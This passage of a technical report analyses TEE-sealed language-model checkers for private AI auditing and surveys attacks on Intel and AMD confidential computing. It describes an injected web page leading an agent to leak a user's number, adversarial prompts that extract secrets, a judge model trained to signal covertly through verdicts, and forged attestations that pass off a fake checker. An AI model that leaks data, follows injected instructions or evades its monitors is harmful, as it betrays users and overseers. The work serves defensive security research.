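Shumailov and colleagues considered all three only partly achievable when their paper appeared in January 2025. A model's weights don't change while it answers, but intermediate results stay in the GPU's memory. According to the paper, NVIDIA's H100 and H200 have no mechanism that guarantees a clean state, so operators have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between uses. That would be only a small inconvenience for an occasional inspection of the lab's log.

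They also tested whether a model could replace an exact calculation. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points and asked whether a proposed colouring was valid, meaning that no two connected points had the same colour. The model was right 35% of the time. It accepted only 14% of the valid colourings, although 83% of those it accepted were valid. These figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were valid, so a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about twice as often.

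Newer models would probably do better, but an ordinary program can check a colouring without errors. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that the model succeeded more often at writing such a program, which supports leaving exact comparisons to code, as KNOX does.

### What leaks through the answers

Duddu and He built a working version of the idea, called Trusted Model Environment, on a server with Intel TDX and an H100. They tested it on three tasks:

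| Task | Example | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about one party's document | Does this medical note describe stable angina? | 250 documents, 1,250 questions |
| Find what several parties' lists have in common | Which kinds of fraud appear in both lists of suspicious accounts? | 250 encyclopedia summaries in 14 classes |
| Search a private collection | Which patient record fits these symptoms? | 1,000 passages, 250 queries |

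The test data came from public collections. Detection software marked names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers in the data as secrets. The researchers then asked three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, ordinary questions and questions designed to extract the secrets.

A TEE alone gave little protection against the second kind, because the model's answers themselves revealed the secrets. Duddu and He therefore trained each model to withhold secrets even when they disturbed its internal activations to encourage a leak. They also had a second model, Qwen3-8B, check every answer and rewrite any that still revealed secret information. The next table gives the share of answers that disclosed a secret, verbatim or paraphrased. Each range covers the three models. "Indirect" questions ask for a description of the secret instead of the secret itself.

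| Task and type of question | No defence | After training | With the monitor as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document, adversarial | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Document, indirect | 49–66% | 19–34% | 2–5% |
| Lists, adversarial | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Lists, indirect | 15–64% | 10–14% | 3–4% |
| Search, adversarial | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% |
| Search, indirect | 67–100% | 13–89% | 1–5% |

The training sometimes increased leakage. On the search task, it raised Gemma's leakage under indirect questions from 67% to 89%, and only the monitor brought it down to 5%.

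Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible, but whether it is depends on how many questions the other party may ask. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of revealing a secret, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 answers will reveal one.

The true rates may also be higher. Duddu and He acknowledge that their figures are a lower bound, because they counted only secrets that the detection software found. That software looked for names and dates, but a lab's most valuable secret may be a few lines of unreleased code. Qwen3-8B was both the monitor and the judge that scored disguised leaks, so a leak that this model tends to overlook could get past the monitor and go uncounted. For the list task, the figures for literal leaks and for all leaks are identical throughout, so they add no separate evidence about disguised leaks.

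The defences also lowered the models' scores on general-knowledge and common-sense questions by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. On the list task, Gemma's accuracy score dropped from 0.778 to 0.638, while the other two models' scores barely changed.

Hardware attestation added at most 0.18% to the running time. Keeping secrets out of free text added far more. A model answered a question about a document in 1.9 to 3.2 seconds, but the monitor took another 8.6 seconds, and rewriting a flagged answer took 29.4 more. At 10.5 seconds per entry, processing the lab's 1,000,000 actions one at a time would take about four months. A checker that may answer only "yes" or "no" can avoid this delay, because a few lines of ordinary code can block any other output.

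Even without reading any text, someone watching the server might infer an answer's length from the time it takes, so the system pads every answer to a fixed length. In a search, the records that the computer opens may also reveal which ones match the query. An observer could identify a relevant record this way 63% of the time, but only 5% of the time when the system read the whole collection in a fixed order for every query. Duddu and He consider this method too slow for more than about 100,000 records. The lab's checker reads every entry anyway, so the records it opens don't reveal which ones are relevant.

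### A plan that both sides sign

Trusted Model Environment leaves open how two distrustful parties would agree on what the model should do. *Auditor in a box: tools for third party auditing* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, concentrates on that problem and comes with open-source software. The procedure has four steps:

1. The parties write a plan that lists the inputs, the processing steps and the permitted outputs. Each step is either a piece of program code or a prompt for a named open-weight model.
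2. Both parties sign the plan, including the exact code and prompts.
3. Each party encrypts its data with a public key whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
4. The TEE carries out the plan and sends each party only the output that the plan assigns to it.

Neither side can change the plan without the other's signature, so a lab could not later revise the prompt on its own. This provides the flow governance that Trask and colleagues ask for.

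Writing the plan is likely to take longer than running it. The post compares the writing to drafting a contract, where one side proposes a text and the other edits it. It calls for tools that show how a prompt behaves on data the parties have not yet seen. The lab and the regulator could try their draft on invented log entries and find out before they sign whether they agree that "fine, same set-up as Tuesday" is an approval.

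A companion paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, applies the same procedure with the lab as the monitor. AI labs want to examine customers' conversations for misuse, and some dangerous patterns show up only across many messages. Customers worry that the lab could use the same system to look for other things, such as their political views. In this version, the lab stores the conversations encrypted, and only the TEE can decrypt them. The lab may ask only questions within the scope that it and the customer have signed.

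According to the paper's abstract, the system never evaluates a question outside this scope. But the question and the scope are both written in words, so a language model has to decide whether the question falls within the scope, and the claim holds only if the model decides correctly. A fixed list of permitted questions would be safer, though less flexible.

### Fifty-two bits a year

The post recommends limiting the output with ordinary code, so that the limit holds even if the model misbehaves or someone has completely fooled it. If the code allows one yes-or-no answer a week, at most 52 bits leave the box in a year.

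Identifying one action among a million takes 20 bits. At one bit a week, a regulator who misused every answer would need 20 weeks to do this, and so could identify two actions in a year. Copying a 128-bit encryption key would take about two and a half years. At eight bits per character, a year's answers could spell out six characters.

The limit holds only if the parties count everything the regulator can observe. If the box sometimes gives no answer, each week has three possible outcomes, which carry $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so the yearly maximum rises to 82 bits. If an answer can arrive on any day of the week, its timing reveals still more, so the box should release its answers at a fixed time.

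In *Agentic Witnessing*, a sealed model inspects a private dataset, such as a company's source code, and answers a limited number of true-or-false questions about it. Ten answers reveal at most ten bits, however long the verifier takes to ask the questions. This fixed total is easier for the lab to reason about than a weekly allowance that never ends.

Neither kind of limit controls which bits get out, so the agreement still has to restrict what the questions can be about. A single bit can be very valuable if it reveals whether the lab has started training a new model.

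### Appealing against a flag

Judge models make mistakes, so the post proposes an appeals process. It argues that if a flag is wrong, some evidence must exist that would show this, and the flagged party has every reason to produce it. Within a fixed period, that party can do one of two things:

- It can propose a small correction to the data, such as fixing a spelling mistake that misled the model, and have the box repeat the check.
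- It can propose a second question whose answer would clear it.

Suppose the judge model flags a connection because it does not count "fine, same set-up as Tuesday" as an approval. The lab could use the box to check whether the same employee explicitly approved a connection to the same address on Tuesday. The box runs this appeal under prompts that both sides have signed, so the lab does not have to show Tuesday's messages to the regulator.

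The argument behind this process is too optimistic. An employee who approved the connection by telephone may have left no record, so an innocent lab would have nothing to submit. The post also suggests that a good appeals process makes it practical to use a more sensitive judge that raises more false alarms. That may be true for a few dozen flags a year, but not for the tens of thousands that the lab's log would produce at KNOX's error rates.

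A dishonest party could also keep proposing corrections until one removed a justified flag. To discourage this, the box records every rejected appeal in a public ledger that nobody can edit. A lab searching for a loophole would leave a long series of rejected appeals, whereas an honest lab would make only an occasional correction, which would succeed at the first attempt.

The ledger records only attempts made inside the sealed system. Because the judge model is open-weight, the lab can test corrections against a copy on its own computers and submit only the one that works. The public record would then show one successful appeal and no failures.

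When an appeal succeeds, a model inside the box adds a short public summary of the change, which weakens the output limit. A five-word summary from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can carry up to $5 \times \log_2 10{,}000 \approx 66$ bits, more than a year of weekly verdicts. The box could instead choose from 16 standard reasons, which would reveal at most four bits per appeal.

### A demonstration without error rates

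The software runs in a confidential virtual machine from Tinfoil. In the worked example, a user uploads her chat messages, and an AI lab may ask only what percentage of the conversations are about work. The software checks that the question is permitted, classifies the conversations and releases only totals for groups of at least three. The user can confirm through attestation that the machine ran the published code.

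This demonstration shows that signed plans, encrypted data, a language model and an output filter can work together on hardware that anyone can rent. It provides no evidence of reliability, because the post gives no figures for how often the model misclassified a conversation, how often a forbidden question got through, or how many appeals reached the right result. According to the post, the public version is also insecure, because anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data. A restart may erase everything, and no one with a real motive to break the system has tried.

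### Scoring grant applications with a secret rubric

In the designs described so far, the parties keep their data secret but know which model will read them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a case where the model is secret instead. A public agency uses a language model to give research proposals a preliminary score. It hides the model and the scoring rubric from applicants, who might otherwise tailor their writing to the model instead of proposing better research. Applicants still want to know that the agency ran the model it declared on the text they sent.

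The agency first publishes signed hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and software in a tamper-evident log. A program removes any content in each proposal that a human reader would not see, since such content could contain instructions to the model, and reports anything suspicious. The model scores the cleaned text inside a TEE. The TEE signs a bundle containing the score report, a timestamp, the software's measurement, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text and the model's full input. A human panel reads the report and decides whether to fund the proposal.

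The applicant has a copy of the original file, so the agency cannot claim to have received a different one. The weakest step is the cleaning, which takes place outside the TEE. A dishonest agency could delete an important paragraph then, and the bundle would still contain correct hashes of the original and the shortened text. An auditor could detect the deletion by cleaning the original again, if the program always gives the same result. Running the cleaning program inside the TEE would be a simpler safeguard.

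The secrecy is also unlikely to last. Applicants receive their score reports, and a university that submits hundreds of proposals a year can compare its reports to learn what raises scores. Bicakci acknowledges this risk. The paper presents a design without a prototype or measurements, so it is weaker evidence than Duddu and He's tests.

### Showing users what leaves the box

An output limit controls how much information leaves the TEE but doesn't show the data's owner what information left. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called "confine or declare". Data derived from a user's input stay in the TEE unless the service first records their exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read.

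The CORDE system is meant for AI agents that have to contact outside services. The agent's program wraps the user's data in a form that the program cannot send. To release data, the program submits a declaration to a ledger in a second TEE. When the ledger confirms the entry, the program receives a copy that it can send once, and only to the declared recipient.

The ledger numbers each user's declarations. When a user asks for them, the ledger signs the latest number together with a nonce the user has just supplied. If the number is 40, the user checks that declarations 1 to 40 are all there. The provider could try to show users a second ledger with less incriminating declarations, so the agent's service also tells the user in advance which ledger's public key it will use.

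The team demonstrated the log with invented data. A user told an agent a confidential reference number and asked it not to share the number. Later, the user asked for a café's opening hours, and a manipulated web page caused the agent to send the number to an outside address. The agent's reply mentioned only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing request, including the number.

CORDE slowed the agent by 0.44% across 723 tasks, from an average of 153.66 seconds to 154.34. The outside servers received 13,402 requests, and every one matched a declaration in the log. The agent completed 13% of the tasks, with or without CORDE, so the test provides little evidence about more capable agents. But each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, which would add little to most requests.

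The log does not prevent a leak, and the user may discover one too late to undo it. Shiina and colleagues also assume that the provider will not declare text with a hidden meaning that only it can decode, because users might later examine the record and lose trust. This assumption is reasonable for a company that depends on its customers, but less so for a rival with no reputation to protect.

Declarations work best with output limits. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for signs of misuse across a customer's requests. According to Shiina and colleagues, it limits what each safety review may disclose, but limiting the total over many reviews remains an open problem. If the lab's checker declared every verdict and appeal summary, the lab could add up how much the regulator had learned and stop when the total reached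 the agreed maximum.

### When the prover submits doctored records

A sealed model, like a tamper-evident log, cannot detect entries that were false when the lab wrote them. The lab's log is supposed to describe events elsewhere, which the model cannot observe. A grant applicant has little opportunity for this kind of fraud, because the agency evaluates the proposal itself.

The parties could let the box collect the records itself by sending many queries to the lab's data centre. To deceive the box, the lab would have to falsify answers from several systems and keep them consistent. If the network equipment reports 20,000 outside connections and the agents' own records list 19,000, the box can flag the difference without revealing either list. However, the lab still owns the machines that answer the queries, and each new connection to the box is another possible route for an attack.

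*Auditor in a box* relies on people for this part. An independent evaluator with access to the lab's systems works out which questions are worth asking, turns them into automatic checks, and returns periodically to confirm that the checks are still connected to the real systems. The post cites METR as a precedent, which evaluates AI models and has placed a tester inside the AI developer Anthropic.

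The evaluator could also have a test agent make an outside connection at an unannounced time, then use the box to check whether the log contains it. This would reveal whether the log drops connections indiscriminately, but not whether the lab removes only its own violations.

### Open judges and closed judges

*Auditor in a box* accepts that a lab can practise on its own copy of an open judge model, and suggests two defences. One is to approve several interchangeable models and let the box choose among them at random. The other is to let each party add a filter that looks for manipulated inputs, and keep it secret so the other party cannot practise against it.

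Random choice is not the only way to use several models. The box could also run all of them and take a majority vote, or flag an entry if any one of them objects. With five models, the choice affects both the chance that a doctored entry passes and the number of false alarms:

| | One model at random | Majority of five | Any one objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry misleads one model | Passes 20% of the time | Never passes | Never passes |
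| Entry misleads two models | Passes 40% of the time | Never passes | Never passes |
| Entry misleads three models | Passes 60% of the time | Always passes | Never passes |
| Entry misleads all five | Always passes | Always passes | Always passes |
| False alarms, if each model wrongly flags 4% of innocent entries | 4% | 0.06% | 18.5% |

The last row again optimistically assumes that the models' errors are independent. A majority vote still seems the best compromise for a long log, because it resists an entry that misleads one or two models and keeps false alarms low, though it takes five times as much computing as random choice.

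Because the filters are secret, the lab would have to give code it can't inspect access to its log. To limit the risk, the post proposes giving each filter read-only access and allowing it to output very little. An open model inside the TEE could also examine the filter's code and report whether the code does anything forbidden. Shumailov and colleagues suggest this kind of check for private software in general, but say it gives only a soft guarantee.

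The parties could instead keep the judge model's weights secret, so the lab cannot practise on a copy. Attestation can still confirm that the same model runs every time, and both parties can test it on sample entries. It may even be enough for the regulator alone to trust the model, since the regulator is the one relying on the verdict.

The lab would then have to worry that the model could leak information through its verdicts. Suppose the regulator's supplier has trained the model to flag an innocent entry whenever a particular research method appears in the log. The lab would win its appeal, but the regulator would already know that the lab uses the method. Testing is unlikely to reveal this behaviour, because the lab doesn't know which method to include in its test entries.

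The output limit restricts the damage to at most one bit a week. A majority vote among closed models from different makers reduces it further. If five companies in five countries each supply a model and the box releases only the majority's verdict, three of them would normally have to collude to send a signal. If each supplier independently had a 10% chance of being corrupt, there would be about a 0.9% chance that at least three were corrupt.

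One corrupt model can still decide the verdict when the other four are evenly split. Ambiguous entries are therefore the easiest place to hide a signal, and an uncorrupted model is also most likely to be wrong about them. The box could treat any three-to-two vote as undecided and send the entry to people both sides have chosen, but those referrals would then have to count towards the output limit.

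## Attacks on trusted execution environments and the defences proposed

The prototypes all assume that the chip protects the secrets stored in it and signs only true reports. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly broken one or both assumptions on Intel and AMD server processors, including fully updated ones. The lab and the regulator need to know how much access each attack required and whether the manufacturer can fix the flaw.

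### What the chip makers exclude

The memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's TEEs shuts out hostile software and defeats some physical attacks, such as reading the memory chips after the machine is off. But Rezabek and colleagues point out that both companies exclude active tampering with the hardware from their threat models.

According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's design protects against a cloud company as the machine's operator but relies on the company not to tamper with the hardware. They think recent physical attacks confirm that the threat model should exclude such attacks. For a checker in the lab's building, though, the regulator would have to trust the lab not to tamper with the hardware.

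*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a physical attack on TEEs for under $1,000, using second-hand equipment. Earlier research put the cost at about $170,000, and some companies that rely on TEEs have dismissed physical attacks as requiring expensive laboratory equipment.

### Identical data, identical ciphertext

The processor encrypts each block of memory using a secret key $K$ and the block's address $a$, so data $d$ become the ciphertext

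$$C = E_K(a, d)$$

Nothing in this formula changes over time. Identical data at the same address therefore always encrypt to identical ciphertext.

When memory encryption always turns the same value at the same location into the same ciphertext, anyone who can watch the encrypted memory can tell when a value repeats. Suppose one location in the checker's memory only ever holds "compliant" or "violation". An observer sees two ciphertexts there, and the rarer one probably means "violation".

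The formula also doesn't guarantee that a block holds the latest data, a property called freshness. An old ciphertext still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect that it is out of date. Sealed files have the same weakness when someone restores an old copy, but here it affects the memory of a running machine.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this problem, because it varied the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

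### Four attacks on the memory bus

Researchers have published four attacks that exploit these weaknesses through the memory bus, which connects the processor to its memory. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Products affected | Access and cost | Guarantee removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Physical access; under $1,000 | Confidentiality, including that of attestation keys |
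| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Limited physical access; under €50 | Integrity and confidentiality |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Confidentiality, including that of Intel attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the host's software; $159 in parts | Integrity, and on TDX also confidentiality and truthful attestation |

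The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that it had extracted SGX attestation keys, which would let an attacker pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code without SGX's protection. After a KU Leuven research group's BadRAM attack in 2024, Intel and AMD issued software fixes, and AMD's firmware now checks the memory when the machine starts. The university reports that the group's later attack, Battering RAM, gets past these defences.

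TEE.fail extended the problem to current servers. Chuang and colleagues extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but not AMD's own attestation key. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

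The team also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads with no TEE protection, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. The usual way to link a GPU to the processor is to include the GPU's report in the processor's signed report, but this fails if the attacker can sign any processor report they like.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) is the most worrying of the four for a checker in the lab's building. The researchers changed the launch measurement of a virtual machine they controlled to that of a trusted program, and the processor signed the false measurement with its genuine key. A lab could use this to run a program that always prints "no violation found" and have the chip certify it as the agreed checker. The lab would not need to steal a key, so an investigation that looked for stolen keys would find nothing.

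TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks. This mode would stop the attacker from reading another customer's virtual machine, but not from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. The attack has a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

The vendors have responded to each attack in much the same way. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain out of scope. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. Both companies also consider DDRop outside their threat models, and its discoverers say that no simple software patch can fix it.

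### Attacks by software alone

Excluding physical attacks would be easier to accept if the TEEs reliably withstood malicious software, which they are supposed to do. In 2026, several teams broke AMD's SEV-SNP without touching the machine:

| Attack | Processors affected | Access needed | Guarantee removed | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January) | Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Administrator control of the host | Integrity; the attacker could run code inside the virtual machine | Rated it medium severity; issued updates from July 2025 |
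| Fabricked (April) | Confirmed on Zen 5; updates also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Control of the host's firmware and hypervisor | Confidentiality, integrity and truthful attestation | Acknowledged it and issued firmware updates |
| Root secret extraction (May) | Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP | Full control of the host and its firmware | Truthful attestation for every firmware version | Saw no need for action on the extraction itself |

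The details of StackWarp come from The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), and the details of Fabricked come from Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

The extraction of Milan's root secret is the most serious of the three for old verdicts. To derive a separate signing key for each firmware version, the chip, in simplified form, starts with a root secret $s_{255}$ and hashes it repeatedly:

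$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

Firmware version 10 receives $s_{10}$. An attacker who steals $s_{10}$ can calculate $s_9$ and all earlier values, but not $s_{11}$, because nobody can reverse the hash. This protection depends on keeping $s_{255}$ secret, but Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from a Milan processor. Anyone who has $s_{255}$ can calculate the key for any version, including ones AMD has not yet released, so checking the firmware version in the report no longer protects the regulator.

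AMD replied that it did not believe "any action is necessary", because the attacker first has to exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. This is a weak answer, because versioned keys are supposed to limit the damage after someone breaks old firmware, and Shen and Qin showed that they don't on this generation. Several of their proposed remedies would change the chip's hardware or its permanent start-up code, which AMD cannot replace in processors it has already sold. The regulator should therefore refuse attestations from Milan.

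Newer processors are not safe by default either. XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) presents another software-only attack on SEV-SNP that can read and modify protected memory and forge valid attestation reports. It targets the same part of the processor as Fabricked, which became public five months earlier.

Shen and Qin also mention an earlier attack that exploited hardware-description tables supplied by the host, which AMD's launch measurement does not cover. This is an example of the incomplete measurement that Gloria Z warned about.

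### Side channels

A host may also learn something about protected data without reading the memory. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research claiming that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine by observing caches and timing. Intel says programs inside the TEE can prevent this if their developers follow its guidance. The checker's developers would therefore be responsible for this defence. Most of a language model's arithmetic follows the same pattern for any text of a given length, but the program that splits text into tokens looks up different entries for different words, so it needs particular care.

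AMD has closed one of these leaks on newer processors by hiding even the encrypted memory from the hypervisor. TEE.fail got around this protection through the memory bus. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 did not examine leaks through memory access patterns, so it does not show whether TDX 1.5 prevents them.

### Leaked data and forged verdicts

A loss of confidentiality and a loss of truthful attestation harm different people, depending on who hosts the checker:

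| What fails | The lab hosts the checker | The regulator hosts the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The lab can read secret test cases or copy a closed judge model | The regulator can read the lab's log |
| Truthful attestation | The lab can pass off any program as the agreed checker | The regulator can trick the lab's key server into releasing the key to the log |

If the regulator holds encrypted copies of past logs and obtains the key to them, it can read every one, and the lab cannot undo the leak. Sharing keys between machines increases the damage a leak can do. Chuang and colleagues attacked the blockchain network Secret, whose machines all hold the same master key, and one compromised machine was enough to expose the whole network's private data. The lab should therefore encrypt each log with a different key.

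Someone who steals an attestation key can sign reports for programs that never ran. Suppose the regulator has accepted 52 weekly verdicts when researchers reveal that keys can be extracted from the type of processor that runs the checker. If each report went into a witnessed log when it arrived, the lab cannot have forged it later. But the lab may already have had the key when it produced the report, and a forged report's signature looks the same as a genuine one's. If the chip has had the flaw since manufacture, all 52 verdicts are in doubt.

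The regulator may be able to recover from this by rerunning the judge model on the logs the lab committed to at the time. If each log contains 1,000,000 actions, one machine checking 20 actions per second would take about 30 days to check all 52 logs. This works only if the lab still has the logs and both sides have kept the old software, which is a good reason to build re-execution into the agreement from the start, even if both sides currently trust the chip.

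### Patches and revoked keys

The most familiar defence is to update the firmware. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a process called TCB Recovery, which Intel starts when it fixes a flaw in a component the TEE depends on. Operators install the update, and verifiers can then use attestation to check that a machine has it. In February 2026, Intel (2026) released updates for several TDX flaws and rated the advisory high severity.

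Updates work well against software flaws that the manufacturer knows about. The Fabricked team told AMD about its attack in August 2025, but the public learned of it only in April 2026. During those eight months, a regulator could not have known that a report that looked valid might be false. Relying on patches therefore means trusting the manufacturer to act quickly and trusting that nobody else finds the flaw first.

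Patches do not help much against the memory attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption in current processors through an update, and they expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Revoking a stolen key helps only after someone discovers the theft, and a lab that extracts a key from its own processor has a strong incentive to hide the theft. The manufacturer also gains power over the agreement, because it can invalidate a checker by revoking its certificate.

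### What better memory encryption would cost

Processors could prevent these attacks by encrypting the same data differently each time and checking that every block is current. They could, for example, keep a counter for each block and protect the counters with a Merkle tree whose root never leaves the processor, so that restoring old data would produce a mismatch.

The cost explains why server processors don't do this. Suppose each 64-byte block needs an 8-byte counter, and each node of the tree covers eight nodes below it:

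| Protected memory | Blocks | Space for counters | Levels in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 megabytes | $2^{23}$, or 8.4 million | 67 megabytes | 8 |
| 1 terabyte | $2^{34}$, or 17 billion | 137 gigabytes | 12 |

In the worst case, reading one block from the larger memory would require 12 extra checks. Storing recently used parts of the tree inside the processor would avoid many of them, but a program that reads data from all over the memory would still slow down. This slowdown might be acceptable for a checker without an urgent deadline, but manufacturers design servers for customers who care more about speed. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

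TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes adaptive chips, a type of reconfigurable processor, with a layer of sensors on the back that prevents them from starting after tampering. AMD doesn't expect samples until the second half of 2027 and warns that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. These are not server processors, and a shield on the back of a chip would not protect the connection to separate memory modules. New hardware would also require the parties to trust another design that they probably can't inspect.

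### Proof of Cloud

While memory attacks remain possible, the parties need to know that the checker is somewhere an attacker cannot reach, and ordinary attestation doesn't show this. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert an attested connection to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Including a hash of the connection's key in the attestation report is therefore useful but not sufficient, and the regulator also has to establish which machine it is connected to.

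Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which produces what they call a Proof of Cloud. It combines the processor's attestation with evidence from the server's TPM, or security chip:

1. The cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM in one of its servers.
2. The TPM signs measurements of the software that started on the server.
3. The verifier compares these with the measurements in the processor's report. Where both describe the same component, they have to match.
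4. The verifier checks the certificates from the processor's manufacturer and the cloud provider.

This should prevent an attacker from combining a TPM report from a guarded data centre with a processor report from their own building. The team proved this in a formal model that allows for malicious host software, and built a prototype with Intel TDX on Google Cloud. The method doesn't yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for recording software that loads after launch.

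This defence adds a need to trust the cloud provider. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own machines. This is plausible when the provider has no interest in the verdict. It is less convincing if the provider has invested in the lab or is itself the lab, which is possible because some large cloud companies develop AI models. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and orders from law enforcement as ways an attacker could get access. If the regulator is a government agency, the lab might worry most about law enforcement orders.

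### TEE Anchor

Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes a simpler method that any organisation can use. Each supported processor has a unique identifier. The organisation reads the identifier of each machine it guards and signs a certificate containing it. A verifier first checks the ordinary attestation, then confirms that the processor's identifier matches the one in the certificate.

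A key stolen from a different machine would fail this test, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the identifier of the chip it came from. Sakurai's prototype supports SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and the equivalent from the chip designer Arm, though Sakurai could test the Arm version only in emulation. The additional check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines, compared with roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM report, as used in Proof of Cloud. Either delay is negligible in a 14-hour inspection.

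The manufacturers have similar but narrower schemes. AMD can issue special signing keys to cloud providers, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let the owner of an Intel machine vouch for it. TEE Anchor would let the parties use the same organisation and procedure for processors from different manufacturers. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

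The certificate shows that the organisation registered the processor, but not where the processor is now. If someone moves the processor to an unguarded building, the certificate stays valid until the organisation notices and revokes it. Sakurai leaves out attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines, including through a compromised supply chain. The parties therefore also have to trust the organisation's guards, purchasing staff and record-keeping.

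For one checker, the lab and the regulator could jointly act as the organisation. They could buy the processor and memory from randomly chosen suppliers, install them in the jointly guarded room, and each sign a certificate for the processor. The checker's verdict would count only with both certificates. Neither side alone could then substitute another machine, and they wouldn't need to rely on a cloud company. They would still have to guard the room continuously, because someone could install the DDRop device within minutes.

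### Local sealing and proof of location

The parties could also require evidence that the computation took place inside a particular machine, without help from another computer. A small open-source program would seal the checker off from the network while it works:

1. The sender encrypts the input so that the checker can read it only with an additional key held by the sealing program.
2. The sealing program cuts the checker's network connections, releases the key, and signs a statement of the time and place.
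3. The checker computes its output and gives the sealing program a hash of it.
4. The sealing program signs the hash and the finishing time, then restores the connections.

The checker could not read the input before the seal closed, get help from another computer while the seal was closed, or change the output afterwards without changing the hash. The sealing program can restore the checker's memory to its state before the seal closed, to prevent the checker from saving the input and sending it out later.

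The machine can establish its approximate location by exchanging messages with servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives after time $t$, the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 1 millisecond places the machine no more than 150 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area, and deliberately delaying the replies can only make the machine seem farther away. This could reveal that someone has moved the checker to another continent, but not that they have moved it to the building next door.

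The parties now have to trust the sealing program, its clock and the servers that measure the distance. They still depend on the TEE, because the sealing program runs inside it. If the lab has stolen the machine's key, it can put another computer with that key near the servers to answer their messages. If the lab can tamper with the memory at the approved site, the measured location will be correct even though the verdict is false.

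## Confidential AI services in use and what audits of them found

Large companies already use TEEs to process phone users' private messages, even though researchers can break TEEs in the laboratory. These services are good evidence that attested AI can run at scale. They are weaker evidence that it would withstand a hostile state, because the companies paid for the audits themselves and the most detailed audit included no physical attacks.

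### What the phone checks

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, WhatsApp's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute all send AI tasks from a user's device to a server that the company should not be able to see inside. The company is the prover, and the device is the verifier. Gloria Z finds that in the designs of Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil, the device verifies the server's attestation and then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The company also has to publish a log or its source code, since otherwise nobody can tell what the attested program does.

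WhatsApp's service summarises unread conversations and suggests wording for messages, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). The security company Trail of Bits audited it for Meta, WhatsApp's owner. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describe how a request travels:

1. The phone connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta.
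2. A confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor sends the phone its attestation, along with a proof that the internet company Cloudflare has entered the machine's measurement in a public log.
3. The phone checks both with keys built into the app, and closes the connection if either check fails.
4. The virtual machine makes similar checks on two others, which have NVIDIA H100 GPUs. One runs the language model, and the other runs a second model that checks the quality of the answer.
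5. The answer returns to the phone, and the servers keep no copy of the messages.

Meta plans to publish the virtual machine images for anyone to inspect. It shows the model's weights and prompts only to reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

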